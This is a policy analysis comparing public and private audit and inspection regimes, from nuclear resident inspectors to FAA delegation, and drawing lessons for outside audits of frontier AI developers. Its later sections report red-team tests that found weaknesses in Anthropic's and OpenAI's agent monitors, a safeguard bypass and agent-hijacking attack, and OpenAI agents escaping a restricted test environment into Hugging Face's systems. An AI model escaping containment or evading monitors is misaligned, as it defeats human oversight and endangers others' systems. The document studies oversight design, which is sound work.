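The government ended the backlog by law. In 2024 it set final dates, called backstops, for the accounts of each year up to 2027/28, as PSAA's *Annual Reports 2024/25* explains. An auditor who hasn't finished by the relevant date has to issue a disclaimer, a statement that the auditor can't give an opinion. The first date, in December 2024, covered all unfinished audits up to 2022/23, and hundreds of them ended in disclaimers.

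Issuing a disclaimer is honest, and the old accounts were no longer worth much effort. But disclaimers make speed a misleading measure, because an auditor can meet the deadline without saying whether the accounts are right. The next auditor also can't rely on the opening figures and may need several years to rebuild confidence in them.

An AI developer's planned release date could work like a backstop. Auditors who haven't finished by then can say so, but somebody has to decide in advance whether the release goes ahead anyway. If it does, a developer that is slow to provide access can get a disclaimer instead of a bad report, but if the release has to wait, a shortage of auditors could hold up a safe model. A regulator could tell these causes of delay apart by requiring auditors to record the reason for each delay, as Scotland does.

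The British government now plans to restore much of the former system. A new public body, the Local Audit Office, would take over PSAA's responsibilities, set the rules for auditors and oversee their quality. It could also employ its own auditors, so England would again have some public provision. A bill to create the office went to Parliament in July 2025, and ministers aimed to open it in autumn 2026.

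Most of the auditors the new office could hire now work for private firms, which are short of people themselves. England could transfer its salaried auditors in one year, but it may need many years to build another team. A government unsure how best to design AI audits might therefore keep a small team of its own, even if firms look cheaper at first.

### Victoria separates the Auditor-General from the auditors

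In the Australian state of Victoria, the dispute was about political independence. The Auditor-General, Ches Baragwanath, had published reports criticizing the government's handling of contracts. In 1997 Jeff Kennett's government passed a law that moved most of his staff to a separate public body, Audit Victoria. The Auditor-General would remain responsible for the audits but buy them from Audit Victoria or private firms, which would compete for the work.

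The government was introducing competition into many public services, and it argued that an office that both decided how much auditing to do and did the auditing had no reason to keep costs down. The change left the Auditor-General free to sign or reject the final reports.

Opponents replied that the Auditor-General already hired private firms for some audits, so competition didn't require him to lose his own staff. Without that staff, he would find it harder to investigate a suspicion that no contract covered. Hart and colleagues' argument about contracts supports this, since an open-ended search is hard to specify in advance. Opponents also suspected that the government wanted a weaker critic. One of the government's members of parliament, Roger Pescott, resigned over the law, and his party lost his seat.

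Kennett's government fell after the 1999 election. Three independent members held the balance of power, and restoring the Auditor-General's office was among their conditions for supporting a new government. Labor took power under Steve Bracks and reversed the change within months. Audit Victoria had existed for at most two years, too short a time to judge its effect on cost or quality.

The episode is better evidence about accountability. A salary protects auditors from the organisations they audit, but a government can still reorganise their office. The risk for an AI audit office would be greatest when the government had a stake in the result, for example if its military used the model or its economic plans depended on the developer. Victoria's parliament later gave the Auditor-General's independence constitutional protection. Neither the British nor the American AI institute has comparable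 protection.

### England takes back the selection of school inspectors

Ofsted, the English school inspectorate, moved in the opposite direction to local audit. For years it had paid three companies, CfBT, Serco and Tribal, to recruit and manage most of the inspectors who weren't on its permanent staff. In 2015 it ended those contracts and began to select, train and contract with inspectors directly.

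About 3,000 people had been inspecting for the companies. When Ofsted assessed those who wanted to continue, it turned down about 1,200, or 40% of the total. One of its directors said some of them weren't good enough at analysing school data or writing reports. Head teachers wondered how reliable the rejected inspectors' earlier inspections had been.

Ofsted assessed the applicants against the standards for a new job and didn't repeat their old inspections to see how many grades were wrong, so the 40% isn't an error rate. Ofsted also had a reason to be strict, since it had just decided that the old system should end. The result doesn't show that inspectors need a salary either, because many of the people Ofsted kept were serving head teachers and other school leaders, who continued to inspect part-time under contract. Permanent inspectors did give harsher grades than contract inspectors in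 the comparison by Bokhove, Jerrim and Sims, but that doesn't establish which group was more accurate.

Ofsted relied on each company to decide whether an individual inspector was competent. Approving an AI audit firm likewise leaves the firm to decide whether its individual auditors are competent. New Zealand deals with this by appointing a named person for each audit, even when that person works for a firm. According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Financial Statements and Assurance Auditing*, the named auditor is personally accountable for the quality of the work.

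## Inspectors stationed at nuclear plants and banks, and delegated aircraft checks

The public auditors in Scotland and New Zealand may return to the same organisation every year, but they don't work there between audits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at every nuclear power plant all year, and American bank regulators do much the same at the largest banks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a cheaper arrangement, in which it authorises some of a manufacturer's own employees to check aircraft on its behalf. Under all three arrangements the people checking know the company well, and all three have failed badly at least once.

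### Two residents at every nuclear plant

The NRC's predecessor began a trial of resident inspectors in 1974, and the NRC stationed 20 of them at plants in 1978. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the programme expanded to every operating site by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The NRC has about 150 resident inspectors, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

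Resident inspectors are government employees with an office at the plant. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the plant has fixed earlier problems. Federal rules require the plant to provide the office, for which the NRC suggests 250 square feet, and to give inspectors the same access as regular employees. The rules also forbid plant staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming.

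NRC (2026) policy assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. According to NRC staff (1999), the rule from 1988 had been one more resident than reactors, so a site with two reactors had three. A site shouldn't go more than three working days in a row without an inspector. Inspectors must also spend at least 50 hours a year there at night, at weekends or on holidays, on a schedule the plant can't predict.

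Residents are generalists. Visiting specialists from regional offices do much of the work in areas such as security and radiation protection, and they ask the senior resident beforehand what is happening at the plant. A resident who finds a safety problem promptly tells the operators and reports it to NRC managers, who talk to their residents several times a week. The agency publishes its inspection reports. Residents don't run the plant. They can't order it to shut down, but the NRC can, and the plant's licence requires the operators to shut it down under certain conditions.

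Plants pay for their inspections but have no say over who does them. The NRC bills them by the hour, at a little over $300 in recent years, and also charges each reactor a yearly fee of more than $5 million towards its other costs. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* (2026) put the regular inspection programme at about 2,000 hours per site a year, which would cost a site more than $600,000. A plant can't withhold this money from an inspector it dislikes. As in the Gujarat experiment, the inspector's income doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, but here the inspectors are permanent staff instead of private auditors.

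The industry can still press Congress and the president for less inspection overall. In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, together with others already made or still proposed, cut regular inspection hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). That would reduce Weaver's figure to about 1,240 hours per site. Plants kept their two residents, who will take over some of the specialists' work. Weaver argues that plants now need less inspection because they have fewer unplanned shutdowns and serious findings than in 2000. But they improved while the NRC was inspecting them for about 2,000 hours a year, so their record can't show how they will perform with less. An NRC staff member told CNN that inspectors had found problems the plants had missed, some of them significant for safety.

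### How the NRC tries to keep residents objective

A resident can stay at one plant for up to ten years. The limit was once five years, which NRC staff thought had helped keep residents objective, although they were already planning to try seven (NRC, 1997). *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records that the commission approved the increase from seven years to ten because it was having trouble filling the posts. The commission asked its staff to assess later how the change affected recruitment and retention. Whether residents become more lenient between their seventh and tenth years is a separate question and harder to measure.

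The NRC discourages resident inspectors from joining social activities that involve plant employees, and they have to disclose any existing relationships with people at the plant. Under the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, they spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. Managers are supposed to watch each inspector at work at least once a year and have to record the inspector's objectivity in the yearly performance review. The agency defines objectivity as freedom from antagonism as well as partiality.

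Senior managers also ask plants to comment on the NRC's work there. The comments can expose an unfair inspector, but they also let a plant complain about a strict one. The NRC therefore requires managers to check whether a complaint is valid before acting on it.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, had resident inspectors throughout the years when acid ate into the lid of its reactor. Cooling water, which contains boric acid in this kind of reactor, leaked through cracks in the nozzles, the tubes that carry the control rods through the lid, and corroded the steel around them. On 5 March 2002, workers repairing the nozzles came across a cavity 20 to 30 square inches in area. It went through more than six inches of steel, down to a thin inner lining that engineers had not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse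 Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

During the 2000 refuelling shutdown, a resident inspector was shown a picture, reproduced in GAO (2004), of rust and boric acid on the lid. Rust particles were also clogging radiation monitor filters so fast that staff had to replace them every few days. GAO concluded that inspectors knew about signs of leaks and corrosion but didn't realise how serious they were or fully report them. The NRC also considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it did fewer inspections there and asked fewer questions.

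The resident inspectors had some reason not to worry, because in 1993 the industry concluded, and the NRC agreed, that operators would notice a leaking nozzle before it did much damage to the lid, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. The NRC's own task force later blamed the agency for not following up on experience at other plants and not putting together what it already knew about Davis-Besse. The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

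Officials far above the resident inspectors made the most questionable decision. In 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous nozzle cracks, and the NRC asked similar plants to show that their nozzles were safe. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency did this in large part to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, but the NRC's chairman disputed that finding. FirstEnergy later admitted that its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information, and agreed to pay $28 million.

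More access wouldn't have helped the resident inspectors much, because they already had the evidence. A corrosion specialist might have understood the picture of the lid, and somebody who connected the rust, the acid and the filters might have asked for an inspection. NRC rules now make it a little harder to connect such signs, because managers have to ensure that inspectors don't track trends in minor issues. The rule keeps attention on serious problems, but the signs at Davis-Besse were more alarming together than separately. The standing office did have one advantage, since it could use what happened at Oconee to decide which other plants to question.

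### Examiners inside large banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury, examines national banks, and the Federal Reserve examines the companies that own them. Both have teams that each work on one large bank all year, often from offices in the bank's buildings. Anthropic cites these examiners as the precedent for METR's arrangement. By law, OCC examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

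Examiners send their findings to the bank and to their own managers. If the bank doesn't fix a problem, the regulator can lower its rating, negotiate an agreement or issue a formal order. Regulators can also restrict a bank's business and remove its managers, but an individual examiner can't. Unlike the NRC's inspection reports, bank examiners' findings and ratings are confidential, so outsiders usually learn about a problem only when the regulator issues a public order or the bank fails. Confidentiality makes it easier for banks to be open with examiners, but harder for outsiders to notice when examiners have been lenient.

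A large team of examiners can still miss a serious problem. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank lost more than $6 billion on derivatives traded in London. Senate investigators found that the bank had omitted the office responsible from several of its regular reports to the OCC, and that the OCC hadn't noticed.

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had done so little to prevent the financial crisis. Beim and his colleagues interviewed about two dozen people, most of them at the Fed. Interviewees described staff who were afraid to contradict their bosses and findings that weakened as colleagues sought consensus. They also said supervisors deferred to the banks, partly because they thought they needed the banks' goodwill to get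 information. One said he had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks.

If three weeks is typical, a posting limit of several years comes far too late. But this was one person's impression, and people looking back on a crisis may exaggerate the faults that seem to explain it. The interviews are better evidence of how staff felt their own managers treated them. Someone who has learned not to contradict a boss at the Fed may not contradict a banker either, even if they are completely independent of the bank. Beim's report recommended hiring people who would speak up, even if some of them were disruptive.

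Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined the New York Fed in October 2011, says she lost her job because of the same culture. She examined Goldman Sachs and concluded that it had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. She says her superiors pressed her to change that finding and dismissed her in May 2012 because she refused. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on in 2014. In one recording, a senior Fed official called a Goldman transaction legal but shady, and his team then raised it with the bank only cautiously.

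The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. Goldman said it did have a conflict-of-interest policy. Dudley told a Senate hearing that his staff weren't captured, and said their job was more like a fire warden's than a police officer's. Two courts rejected Segarra's lawsuit because the law she relied on protects people who report breaches of laws or regulations, and the Fed's guidance was neither. Neither court decided whether her finding was right.

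Supervisors sometimes have good reasons to overrule a new examiner, so the dispute by itself doesn't prove capture. It would be easier to judge if the office had kept the original finding on file, with a note of who changed it and why. An AI audit office could require this record for every finding that its managers weaken or remove.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the third step in an audit

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found many of its problems but didn't make the bank fix them in time. The bank's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it failed in March 2023 after depositors tried to withdraw their money all at once. It had 31 unresolved supervisory findings by then, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent months preparing a formal agreement on its risk management and were planning to lower its rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they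 did either.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led its review, which blamed the bank's managers first. The review also found that supervisors had underestimated the danger as the bank grew, and that a policy shift towards lighter supervision had made them collect more evidence before acting. Between 2016 and 2022 the Fed's supervision staff shrank by 3% while the assets of American banks grew by 37%. Another governor, Michelle Bowman, objected that the review was the work of one board member and called for an independent review.

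DeAngelo's definition of audit quality has two steps, finding a flaw and reporting it. For safety there is a third, which is getting the company to fix it:

protection = P(find) × P(report, if found) × P(fixed in time, if reported)

Suppose examiners find 80% of a bank's serious flaws and report 90% of those, and the bank fixes half of the reported flaws in time. This prevents harm from 36% of the serious flaws (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5). If better examiners found 90% of the serious flaws, the share would rise to about 41%. If the regulator instead set firm deadlines and the bank fixed 80% of the reported flaws in time, it would rise to about 58%. An AI developer that changes its models every few months could outgrow an unresolved finding even faster than Silicon Valley Bank did.

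### What studies of bank supervision measured

Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, tested whether supervision makes banks safer by studying what happened after a regulator of savings institutions moved a district office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Most of the office's supervisory staff didn't move, and it examined institutions less often. Those institutions then took more risks than comparable ones elsewhere, and more of them failed, at a greater cost. The district included Texas, which later had a property crash, so the result depends on how well the comparison accounts for local conditions. The move also shows that a standing office can lose much of its knowledge when staff leave.

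*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with banks of the same size in other districts that don't. The more closely supervised banks had safer loans and steadier results, and they didn't grow more slowly or earn less.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) provides the best evidence about leniency. Many American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, which take turns examining them on a schedule fixed by law. Agarwal and colleagues could therefore compare how the two applied the same rules to the same bank. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. More banks failed where state supervisors were more lenient, which suggests the federal supervisors weren't just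 too harsh.

Both kinds of supervisor are salaried public employees, so a salary alone doesn't produce consistent judgements. Agarwal and colleagues found that the state supervisors gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. They found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. This is somewhat reassuring for an AI audit office whose staff could earn more at a developer, but the pay gap may be much wider in AI than in banking.

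None of these studies compared resident examiners with visiting ones. They are evidence for more supervision and for having two separate bodies examine the same bank, but not for stationing examiners there.

### The manufacturer's employees who check for the FAA

The FAA has to approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all the checks with the agency's own staff would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. So the FAA delegates many of the checks to the manufacturer's employees.

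The manufacturer proposes plans for showing that each part of the aircraft meets the rules, and the FAA decides which plans to handle itself and which to delegate. For a delegated plan, authorised employees of the manufacturer review the tests and calculations and approve them on the FAA's behalf. These employees can refuse approval, but only the FAA can withhold the certificate or ground the aircraft.

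Until 2009 the FAA appointed individual engineers at Boeing, who reported directly to the agency. It then authorised a unit within Boeing whose members the company chose and supervised. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the unit, which had about 1,500.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but the FAA's engineers were never fully informed of the change. The FAA initially delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing's own employees judged the evidence for most of these plans, although Stein and colleagues describe public bodies as heavily involved in every step of aircraft audits.

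A US House committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a 2012 simulator test and had found the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but none of them told the agency, and no rule required them to. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives, 39% said they had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

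Other reviewers were less critical of delegation. In 2019, an international group of regulators also found signs of undue pressure, but put much of the blame on how information about MCAS was scattered across documents. A committee that advised the US transport secretary called the certification system effective and recommended improving delegation, not ending it. FAA engineers with the same incomplete documents might also have missed the problem. But that doesn't excuse the system, because the authorised employees had better information than the FAA and kept it inside the company.

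Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA must approve the individual members of these units and give them advisers from its own staff, and managers who interfere with their work can face penalties. The agency must also examine the assumptions behind critical new features before it delegates checks on them. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made interference and retaliation harder, but that managers could still affect unit members' pay and ranking for layoffs.

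A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. The fault was in manufacturing, not design, but it had a similar effect on the FAA. The agency limited Boeing's production and put more inspectors in its factories. Its head, Mike Whitaker, said the FAA had been too hands-off and too focused on paperwork.

In September 2025 the FAA again let Boeing issue the final safety certificates for some new aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The FAA could run a fairly clean test of delegation by comparing defects later found in aircraft certified during its own weeks with those found in aircraft certified during Boeing's.

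### When it helps to be on site

Being on site helps most when the evidence is temporary or hard to send elsewhere, such as a repair in progress or the way staff respond to an alarm. A resident inspector can also enter the control room unannounced at two in the morning, without having to travel to the plant. Charnock and colleagues expect similar benefits at AI developers, where evaluators on site could follow up an unexpected finding right away and would already know the systems when an incident happened. Being on site helps much less if inspectors don't understand what they see, or if officials elsewhere don't act on it.

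The risk of capture seems greatest when inspectors depend on the company for explanations, their own managers dislike conflict and nobody outside can see what they found. The Boeing representatives were also vulnerable because the company controlled their careers. An understaffed AI regulator might be tempted to authorise a developer's safety researchers in the same way. They would know the models best, but they would need a duty to report directly to the regulator and real protection from their managers.

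Paying inspectors independently of the company has good evidence behind it, mainly from Gujarat, and so does having a second body examine the same company in turn. Limiting the length of postings has some indirect support. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found that auditors of factory working conditions reported fewer violations when one of them had audited the factory before. But the factories may also have improved after the first visit, and nobody has shown whether five, seven or ten years is the right limit for a resident. The rules on friendships with plant employees, the week at another site and the visits by managers seem sensible, but they lack comparable evidence.

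Frontier AI has so few developers that even large audit teams could be staffed. The table shows how many people it would take to audit six developers at the staffing levels of existing arrangements.

| Arrangement | Staff per company or site | Staff for six developers |
|---|---|---|
| NRC residents, site with one or two reactors | 2 | 12 |
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | 36 |
| FAA office overseeing Boeing's unit | About 45 | About 270 |
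| OCC examiners at JPMorgan Chase, 2012 | About 65 | About 390 |

At the earlier assumption of $200,000 per person, these staffing levels would cost between $2.4 million and $78 million a year. The nuclear figure is probably too low for AI, because NRC resident inspectors can call on regional specialists and work with a technology that changes slowly. The banking figure is probably too high, because JPMorgan had around a quarter of a million employees, many times more than any specialist AI developer.

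The small number of developers also creates problems that the NRC doesn't have. The NRC oversees more than 50 sites, so it can move a resident inspector to a plant with a different owner and use a fault at one plant as a warning about many others. With six developers, there are fewer comparisons to make, and each move would send an inspector who knows one company's secrets to a direct competitor. Developers might share less if they doubted that inspectors could keep those secrets.

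A posting limit in years may not suit AI developers either. At the release rate Gomez and colleagues give, a resident who stayed at one developer for ten years would see about 33 major releases. If inspectors grow more attached to their earlier judgements with each model they approve, this could happen much sooner than at a nuclear plant. A shorter limit would reduce that risk, but the regulator would have to prepare new inspectors more often.

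A regulator could supplement a posting limit with alternating audits, modelled on the alternating examinations of American banks. A standing office would audit one major release from a developer and an appointed firm would audit the next, and each could read the other's working papers. With six developers and about twenty major releases a year, each side would do about ten audits a year. If one side were consistently more lenient with the same developers, this should start to show within a few years. Each auditor would also know that another would soon check the same company.

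## What outside assessments of AI developers have shown so far

Outside assessors first worked inside a frontier developer in March 2026, so it is too early to know whether they grow more lenient over the years. There have been few engagements since then, most of them short, and the developer chose the assessors each time. These engagements give some idea of what outsiders can find in a few weeks and how much of it the public gets to read. Public AI institutes have a longer record of testing models, though usually without working inside the companies.

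### Three short visits

In the March pilot, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) and found several previously unknown weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues.

The next visit came after OpenAI's agents got out of a restricted test environment in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated how the agents had behaved. OpenAI gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also far more material than three people could read, so they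 left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that these agents' analyses often missed key details or were wrong or overconfident.

A bigger team would have relied less on AI, whoever employed it. The need for an invitation is a weakness of this particular arrangement. A public office with a legal right of entry could have decided when it had seen enough. Charnock and colleagues recommend a contract that both sides sign before anything goes wrong, which could give appointed auditors much of the same benefit.

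METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's own system for monitoring agents, from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and they too found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. A visiting team has usually left by the time repairs are finished and has to take the company's word for them, whereas a team that stays can repeat the attack.

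OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was published 72 days after the exercise ended. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for getting past a safeguard, but the evaluators had also agreed to let OpenAI redact the summary and not to disclose the redactions independently, so readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed anything. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

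If everyone came in every working day, the three visits took about 65 person-days. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, who would have put in that much time in a single day.

### Eleven weeks of Anthropic's data

METR has also studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. It analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the speed-up came from AI. METR's staff disagreed among themselves about some of these conclusions.

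The firmest figure comes from an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Employees who used the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but this figure deserves much less weight because it comes from informal polls and interviews. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey, partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

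Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These terms were better than those of the summer review at OpenAI because readers know how much they are taking on trust.

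Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR was worried about.

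The safety argument for the redactions is serious, but the commercial argument would lead to the same ones, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Outsiders cannot tell which reason lay behind a particular cut. A second body, such as a public institute whose staff have security clearance, could read the full version and say whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. The engineering colleges in Gujarat did something similar when they repeated the auditors' measurements.

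A second METR report, published on the same day, shows what access to private documents can add. In August, Anthropic had published a risk report that described the speed-up from AI as large but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

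In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. She wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy, based on her reading of that policy and METR's findings. Someone with only the public version could have suspected this but would have had little evidence for it.

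The review also shows that auditing a single report can be slow. It appeared 113 days after the date of the models it judged, slightly longer than the average gap between major releases that Gomez and colleagues give. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer internal models.

### Anthropic's three levels of access

A permanent team could in principle report faster. On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had six people working there on a continuing basis, an arrangement McCandlish describes as separate from the work behind the November reports. According to Reuters, the six have nearly the same access as employees, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture (their technical design). Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent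 chez Anthropic* reports that the company withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers, but says it will generally try to share it if the question is important enough.

To protect Anthropic's secrets, METR has to keep the team's work even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This limits one of the main benefits of having one organisation cover several developers, which is that it can apply what it learns at one to the others. After cracks turned up in nozzles at the Oconee nuclear plant, the regulator could question the operators of every similar plant. If METR's people at Anthropic discover a new way for agents to avoid a monitor, they may not be free to tell METR's people at OpenAI to look for it. A standing public office would raise the same concern about secrets, but a law could allow it to use what it learned at one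 company when it inspected another.

METR's team is on the highest of Anthropic's three levels for outside evaluators. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is on the lowest, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio has published a pilot review of one risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic has said that after that review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. This may be a sensible way to build trust, but it also means that the developer reads an evaluator's review before deciding whether to give that evaluator a larger role.

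Reuters had reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. So METR's terms were negotiated, and an evaluator with a weaker reputation might have got less favorable ones.

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and warns that its findings will reflect what it had time to read. He advises treating the arrangement as a pilot and watching whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. Six people can still do a good audit of a few questions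 that they choose carefully, but their silence about everything else would not mean that they had checked it and found no problems.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models for safety problems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their different tasks. METR will assess monitoring and alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training to help find and fix unwanted behaviour.

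Apollo's task is closest to an audit in the narrow sense, because it will judge specific claims, including that training did not give models a reason to work against their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. Goodfire's work is more like consulting, and a firm that helps repair a model isn't the best judge of whether the repair worked. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

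Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

The rules on talking to employees are stricter. Apollo can't publish anything based on these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. Suppose an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a monitor for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can publish. If the logs are incomplete and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company from gossip, and a formal statement is stronger evidence than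 a casual remark. But it gives OpenAI the most control over the evidence that is hardest to get elsewhere.

OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If any other employee approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule would probably deter an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly. At Boeing, 29% of the employees who checked aircraft for the FAA worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure, and Apollo's terms do little to help an OpenAI engineer with similar worries.

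Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell assessors what they are missing. thezvi adds that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. The terms fall well short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised evaluators in September.

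OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging the main safety claims. She may be right about the technical evidence, since OpenAI is offering source code, training data and versions of models from different stages of training, but its critics mostly complain about access to people.

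Mother Jones reports that OpenAI described METR's assessment as less extensive than the one METR proposed in October. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to read its commentary with some care, but the terms it describes come from the announcements.

### What public institutes have tested

In November 2024 the American and British institutes published their first joint test of a model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested it before its release but published the results about four weeks after the release. The model completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The testers also got past its safeguards and obtained answers it should have refused. By the end of 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 models,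 far more than any embedded team has examined.

Later tests looked at safeguards in more depth. In July 2025, CAISI, the American institute, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then found a way to combine them with a trick that takes control of an AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

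CAISI's salaried testers kept working after they had two findings that they could have written up as minor. A good private team on a fixed fee might well have done the same, but it would have had to pay for the extra days itself.

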